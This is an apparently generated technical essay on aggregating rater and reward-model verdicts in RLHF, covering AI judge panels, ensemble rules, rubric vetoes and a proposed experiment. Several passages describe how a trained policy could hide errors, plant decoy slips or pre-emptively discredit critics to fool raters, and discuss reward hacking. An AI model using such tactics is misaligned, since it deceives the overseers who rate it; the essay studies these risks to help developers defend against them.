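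On one dataset, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but by the second round of discussion usually all seven were right or all seven were wrong. Burdea and Woon's students also moved towards unanimity. A developer who sees seven AI judges agree after a discussion therefore can't count their agreement as seven independent confirmations. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors before any discussion, so they may have few different observations to share.

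A cheaper alternative is to have one model review its own verdicts. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare each pair of answers ten times, then read all ten verdicts with their reasons and make a final choice. That choice was right on 78.6 per cent of 350 pairs, compared with 77.7 per cent for a majority vote of the ten verdicts, a difference of about three pairs.

Morandi also reports that the reviewing step was right in 18 of the 24 cases where it disagreed with the majority. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, which doesn't fit the overall result. The reviewing step gave no usable verdict on 1.4 per cent of pairs, or about five, but that is too few to explain the gap. The evidence that a model can recognise when its own minority verdicts are correct is therefore weak.

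### Discussion compared with more raters

When each rater has a 10 per cent chance of catching a deceptive output, adding independent raters makes a majority less likely to catch it, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Sharing critiques before the vote can be worthwhile in this case even if it takes a lot of resources.

Raters need a second look only when they disagree, which happens on about 41 per cent of panels for both the precise answer and the subtle error. If a second look costs as much as a first judgement, a panel of five costs about seven judgements on average. Spending the same money on seven independent raters would lower the rejection rate for the subtle error from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If a second look costs ten times as much, the panel costs about 25 judgements, but a majority of 25 independent raters would almost never reject the error.

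Live discussion can realistically cost ten times as much as an assessment. Chen and colleagues paid workers $0.05 for an assessment and $0.50 for a discussion. A discussion took 225 seconds of worker time on average, while reading and answering a prepared counterargument took 14 seconds. Discussions took longer largely because people waited for their partners to respond. Written exchanges are therefore a sensible default, with live discussion for disputes they can't resolve.

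*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives a less favourable account of written exchanges. According to its review, Drapeau and colleagues found that simply collecting more labels was more accurate on a fixed budget. But Drapeau and colleagues report that their complete procedure beat simpler voting methods over a range of budgets. Both could be true if the review refers to having workers justify and reconsider every answer, because in the complete procedure workers justify their answers only when they disagree.

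Adding raters is a better use of the budget than sharing critiques when most raters can already see the error. If each rater catches the error 60 per cent of the time, going from five to fifteen independent raters raises the rejection rate from 68 to 79 per cent. It also makes false rejections rarer and avoids the risk that one rater's persuasive critique misleads the others.

Developers can also spread the cost of one discussion over many outputs by using it to write guidelines for other raters. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) did this, paying workers $20 for an hour-long session with ten discussions and ten annotations, compared with $0.30 or $0.50 for an ordinary annotation. Pradhan and colleagues similarly ask workers to find ambiguous examples before labelling begins, then add those examples to the instructions with the correct labels. Raters can learn from guidelines to compare every figure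 with its table, but they can't learn from them about an error that occurs in only one summary.

For AI judges, the main drawback of discussion is the extra computation. Hu and colleagues ended discussions after two to eight rounds, once the distribution of correct verdicts had stabilized, and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all ten rounds. Their stopping test requires counting correct verdicts, so a developer would need labelled outputs to use it.

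### What a policy would learn next

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts reached after discussion. The five-rater model still shows which deceptive outputs such training would reward.

Once a single critic can persuade the whole panel, an error survives mainly if nobody notices it. Suppose the policy rewrites the subtle error so that the catch rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. If raters don't share critiques, this hardly affects the reward and, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of the better-hidden version by only 1.08. If they do, its reward rises from 0.59 to 0.77 and its odds are multiplied by 6.2. Correcting the figure instead multiplies the odds by about 38. Sharing critiques thus creates a strong incentive to be right, which plain majority rule doesn't, but it also strengthens the incentive to hide any remaining errors.

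The policy can also make critics less convincing, so that raters see a critique but trust it less. For example, a summary could warn that "readers without clinical training often misread the safety table", which makes a rater who cites the table seem to be making a beginner's mistake. If such a warning lowered the chance that colleagues accept a valid critique from 0.9 to 0.3, the majority would reject only 17 per cent of such summaries. That would multiply their odds by about 11, a larger increase than halving the catch rate produces.

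A harmless but conspicuous slip in the summary, such as a misspelled drug name, could also work as a decoy. All five raters may notice it and spend the discussion on whether it matters. They may then pay less attention to the wrong figure, yet feel that they have examined the summary thoroughly.

Developers can counter some of these tactics by showing the source passage beside each critique and asking raters to judge each objection separately. They can also track the two acceptance rates on planted errors throughout training. If raters still notice the errors on their own but persuade fewer colleagues, the policy may have learned to discredit its critics. If fewer raters notice the errors, the outputs probably hide them better. This comparison works only if developers write the planted errors in the current policy's style, because errors in older outputs may be much easier to catch.

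## Experiments that optimize against different rules

The incentives described so far come mostly from formulas. To test whether policies follow them, researchers have to optimize against scores combined in different ways and examine the outputs. The closest experiments combine scores from several reward models, or items on an AI judge's checklist, rather than several people's verdicts.

### The mean and the worst case

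A policy can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse, a problem called overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using several reward models could prevent it. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. It scored pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on the resulting preferences. In some runs they mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

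Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined their scores in three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3. The combined score is 1 under the mean, −3 under the worst case and −1 under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5. Another answer that all five models score 0.5 would rank below the first under the mean but above it under the other two rules.

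When Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, quality never declined under the two cautious rules. Under the mean, quality eventually declined, but only with the mislabelled data. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean data and 75 per cent with mislabelled data. In PPO training, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

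Worst-case optimization protects against an overrated answer only if at least one model doesn't overrate it, just as a single-flag veto needs one rater who notices the error. This condition was fairly likely to hold in the experiment because pairs were mislabelled at random, without favouring any particular kind of bad answer. The experiment also counted the gold model's mistakes as correct, so it could not detect them.

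### Failures that every reward model shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five small language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining, as Coste and colleagues' did, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

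The researchers tried combining the reward models' scores with the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation. The median and the minimum posed a technical problem because Bradley–Terry fitting determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Each model's scores for a prompt can therefore all be shifted by an arbitrary constant, and the minimum might come from whichever model had the lowest constant. They fixed this by adding a term to the fitting that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

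They then selected the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts and the best of 32 assistant replies. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected output to an ordinary one, using the largest reward models with separate pretraining:

| Rule | Reddit summaries (%) | Assistant replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
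| Median | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, but those that used the minimum score gained the least. The minimum beat the mean only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, by 72.7 to 72.1 per cent. Eisenstein and colleagues report no reinforcement learning results for the minimum.

Training policies against the other three rules showed no reliable benefit from using a more cautious rule. With the smallest reward models and a weak drift penalty, assistant replies scored 1.22 under the mean and 0.64 under the mean minus one standard deviation, compared with −0.35 for a single reward model. When the penalty was doubled, the two rules scored nearly the same, at 1.75 and 1.70.

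Some failures persisted because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. About half of the assistant's replies became lists, although only 8 per cent of replies in the preference data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble used the mean, so the policy again became less specific even though no single model could veto an output. Using the minimum would not have helped, since all five models favoured the shorter summaries.

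Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers but can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. Optimization moves the policy towards such answers. The larger reward model used for evaluation was trained on the same preference data, so its scores may also have been too favourable. Evaluation with a separate language model without that training showed more overoptimization.

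### More recent tests

The differences between rules can be small. In a test on mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found no rule reliably better than the plain average. By their reported rates, the minimum selected a correct answer on 13 of 120 problems, the mean on 12 and the best single judge on 9. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 44 problems, so every rule selected a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available.

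In another of their audits, going from one reward model to a panel of four reduced the overrating of selected answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The selected answers improved less, with their shortfall from the best candidate falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The larger panels also included different kinds of models, so panel size may not explain the whole change. Afrin and Shihab list a training comparison between the mean and the minimum as future work.

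Another cautious approach is to keep the policy close to its starting point during an early stage of training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They trained a model on fixed preference data at three levels of caution, then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

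The evidence is weak. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the caution setting also strengthened the drift penalty in the second stage, so the versions differed in more than the first stage. The damage measure divides changes by their starting values and counts only periods when the reward model's score grew faster than accuracy. Most of the time the score did not grow faster, and in one run the difference between the two fell to about −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to less varied outputs, but their proof implies that caution makes outputs more varied, and the measured variety barely changed. All three versions trained against the average, so the study could not test training against a minimum.

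### When one failed criterion cancels the reward

When an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, the usual reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, so an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares this with a reward that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

For medical questions, the researchers measured coverage of detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness according to criteria that physicians had written and that training did not use. AI judges applied both sets. The results for a model with four billion parameters were:

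| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The model trained on groups wrote about half as much and met both.

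Grouping changes which improvements pay. Suppose three equally weighted criteria form one group, and the policy meets two of them 90 per cent of the time and the third, a correct decision about urgency, 10 per cent of the time. Under a sum, a small improvement on any of them is worth a third of its size. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the expected reward for the group is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

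A small improvement on the urgent decision now raises the average reward by 0.81 times its size, while an improvement on either easy criterion raises it by only 0.09 times its size. But when a policy rarely meets the hard criterion, most answers get no reward. With eight answers per prompt, the usual number in this study, all eight would fail 51 per cent of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from that group of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes a related problem, that yes-or-no scoring produces many ties.

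The complete method also rewrote the criteria and gave each group a failure clause, such as one that removes credit if a response delays urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once, with no veto, recovered nearly 40 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately, rather than from the veto.

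A test on the untrained model's answers supports this. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. However, deleting the key recommendation lowered the grouped reward by only 0.8 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. The drop was small because an answer that already fails a group receives no further penalty for getting worse on that group. With failure clauses, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points.

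Other methods restrict the veto to particular criteria. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) falls to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall removes credit for both the answer and the other criteria. *CARE*, unrelated to the aggregation method of the same name discussed earlier, updates rubrics during training. It multiplies the ordinary reward by a score of 0 or 1 for each rule against reward hacking, so breaking any one of those rules reduces the reward to zero.

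Unlike a veto on factual errors, these vetoes can fail a vague answer, because the criteria can also require content. A rule can also penalize padding without a veto. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adjusts how much each criterion contributes, and its policies' median responses were shorter than those of a standard method in all 12 comparisons.

All of this depends on the judge applying the criteria correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a weaker judge gave credit for medical criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. Such mistakes rose from 39 to 65 per cent of newly credited criteria during training, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger training judge. The most common mistake was to accept a criterion with several parts when the answer satisfied only some of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asks its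 judge for a single verdict on each group, so the same mistake could go unnoticed and turn a veto back into partial credit.

### Approval from opposed groups

Developers can also require approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses this principle to decide which notes to show under posts. A developer could train a model to write such notes and reward it for approval from both sides.

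In a simplified version, the reward is the approval rate in whichever of two groups approves less. Take three invented notes:

| Note | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted towards A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correct but unwelcome to B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
| Polished, with a subtle error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lower rate penalizes the slanted note heavily, as intended, but it also increases the polished note's advantage over the correct one. With β = 0.1, training on the lower rate multiplies the odds of the polished note over the correct one by 148, compared with about 9 for training on the average.

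Opposed groups may still catch errors that a single group would miss, since each has a reason to check claims that favour the other. This helps most with political slant and least when a persuasive note contains an error that both groups miss, such as a wrong date or a misread table. The ensemble and rubric experiments did not test this kind of reward, so the risk is an inference from the arithmetic. Checking individual objections as well would protect against that risk better than adding more groups.

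### How far a minimum stands in for a veto

The reward models in an ensemble don't usually represent different raters, so taking the lowest of their scores isn't the same as giving each rater a veto. In both of the 2023 studies, the models learned from the same pooled preferences. The spread in their scores reflects uncertainty about the typical verdict, not how many people objected.

In the drug-trial example, one rater in ten flags the subtle error. Suppose five reward models learn from the pooled verdicts of many such raters, and their predicted approval rates average about 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the five predictions will average about 0.88, so taking the minimum gives nearly the same reward as averaging, because each model has already averaged the raters' verdicts. If five human raters judged the summary and a single flag were enough to reject it, they would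 approve it only 59 per cent of the time.

A closer substitute would be a separate reward model for each rater, or for each group with similar expertise. A model trained only on statisticians' verdicts might learn to reject claims based on trials too small to support them. It would need enough of their verdicts, though, and might learn their general strictness instead. The lowest score among these models can also indicate only that an answer is mediocre, whereas a rater's flag identifies a suspected error.

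The ensemble studies are therefore good evidence about protection against mistakes specific to one reward model, but weak evidence about what happens when a minority of people can block an output.

### An experiment with human raters

None of these studies compares majority, veto and truth-wins rules by training policies on the same human raters' verdicts. Researchers could do this at moderate cost by training policies to answer questions about technical reports. The policy, the reward models and the raters should all have the full report, because missing text undermined Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment.

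**Planted errors.** Before training, the researchers would write answers that each contain one known error, sort them into four levels of difficulty, and have 20 people judge each answer. With 50 answers per level, they would estimate each level's average catch rate from 1,000 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, a catch rate of 10 per cent would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The researchers would also have people judge correct answers, some precise and some vague, to estimate false-alarm rates.

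The experiment would compare four rules: majority, averaging, a single-flag veto and "truth wins". Each would get the same budget of rater time, enough for 13,000 verdicts. Five raters would judge each answer privately and cite evidence for any flag, but only truth wins would require checking those flags. If raters flag 15 per cent of the time and checking a flag takes as long as two verdicts, truth wins would take the time of 6.5 verdicts per answer instead of 5. Its budget would then cover 2,000 answers, and each of the others would cover 2,600.

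Half of each budget would go to rating answers from the starting model, and the same verdicts on those answers can be used for every rule. The other half would go to rating answers from partly trained policies, because training may produce errors that the starting model rarely made.

For each rule, the researchers would fit a reward model and train five policies with different random seeds. They should compare policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model, because a veto produces a wider spread of rewards than majority rule, which would otherwise have the same effect as weakening the penalty on drift. Each rule needs several runs because, as Afrin and Shihab stress, answers to many prompts from one trained policy don't count as independent training runs.

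The fitted reward models could blur the differences between the rules. As a check, human panels could directly judge 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, and each rule would be applied to their verdicts to select the best answer to each prompt. This would require 8,000 verdicts for the counting rules and some extra checking for the truth-wins rule.

**Grading.** Experts who had no part in the training verdicts would grade the final answers with the report in front of them, no time limit and no knowledge of which rule had produced each answer. They would record:

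- Subtle errors: how many false claims remain, and how often new raters catch errors of the same kind before and after training, as a test for concealment.
- Vagueness: how many key facts, listed in advance, the answer gives as precisely as the report allows. An honest statement that the evidence is inconclusive would count as precise.
- Usefulness: how well other readers, given only the answer, can answer questions about the report. Confident wrong replies would show directly that an answer had misled them.

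Experts would grade 60 answers from each of the 20 policies and 300 from the starting model, for a total of 1,500. At an average of 20 minutes per answer, this would take 500 hours. If 10 per cent of answers had a subtle error in one group and 20 per cent in another, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs.

If the earlier arithmetic is right, majority rule should leave most of the errors that raters rarely catch, and the single-flag veto should reduce errors but also remove key facts. The truth-wins rule should reduce provable errors while losing less detail. The clearest evidence against this account would be a majority-trained policy that lost its subtle errors as quickly as one trained under truth wins. That would suggest general habits, such as checking the source, matter more than the rule that combines the verdicts.
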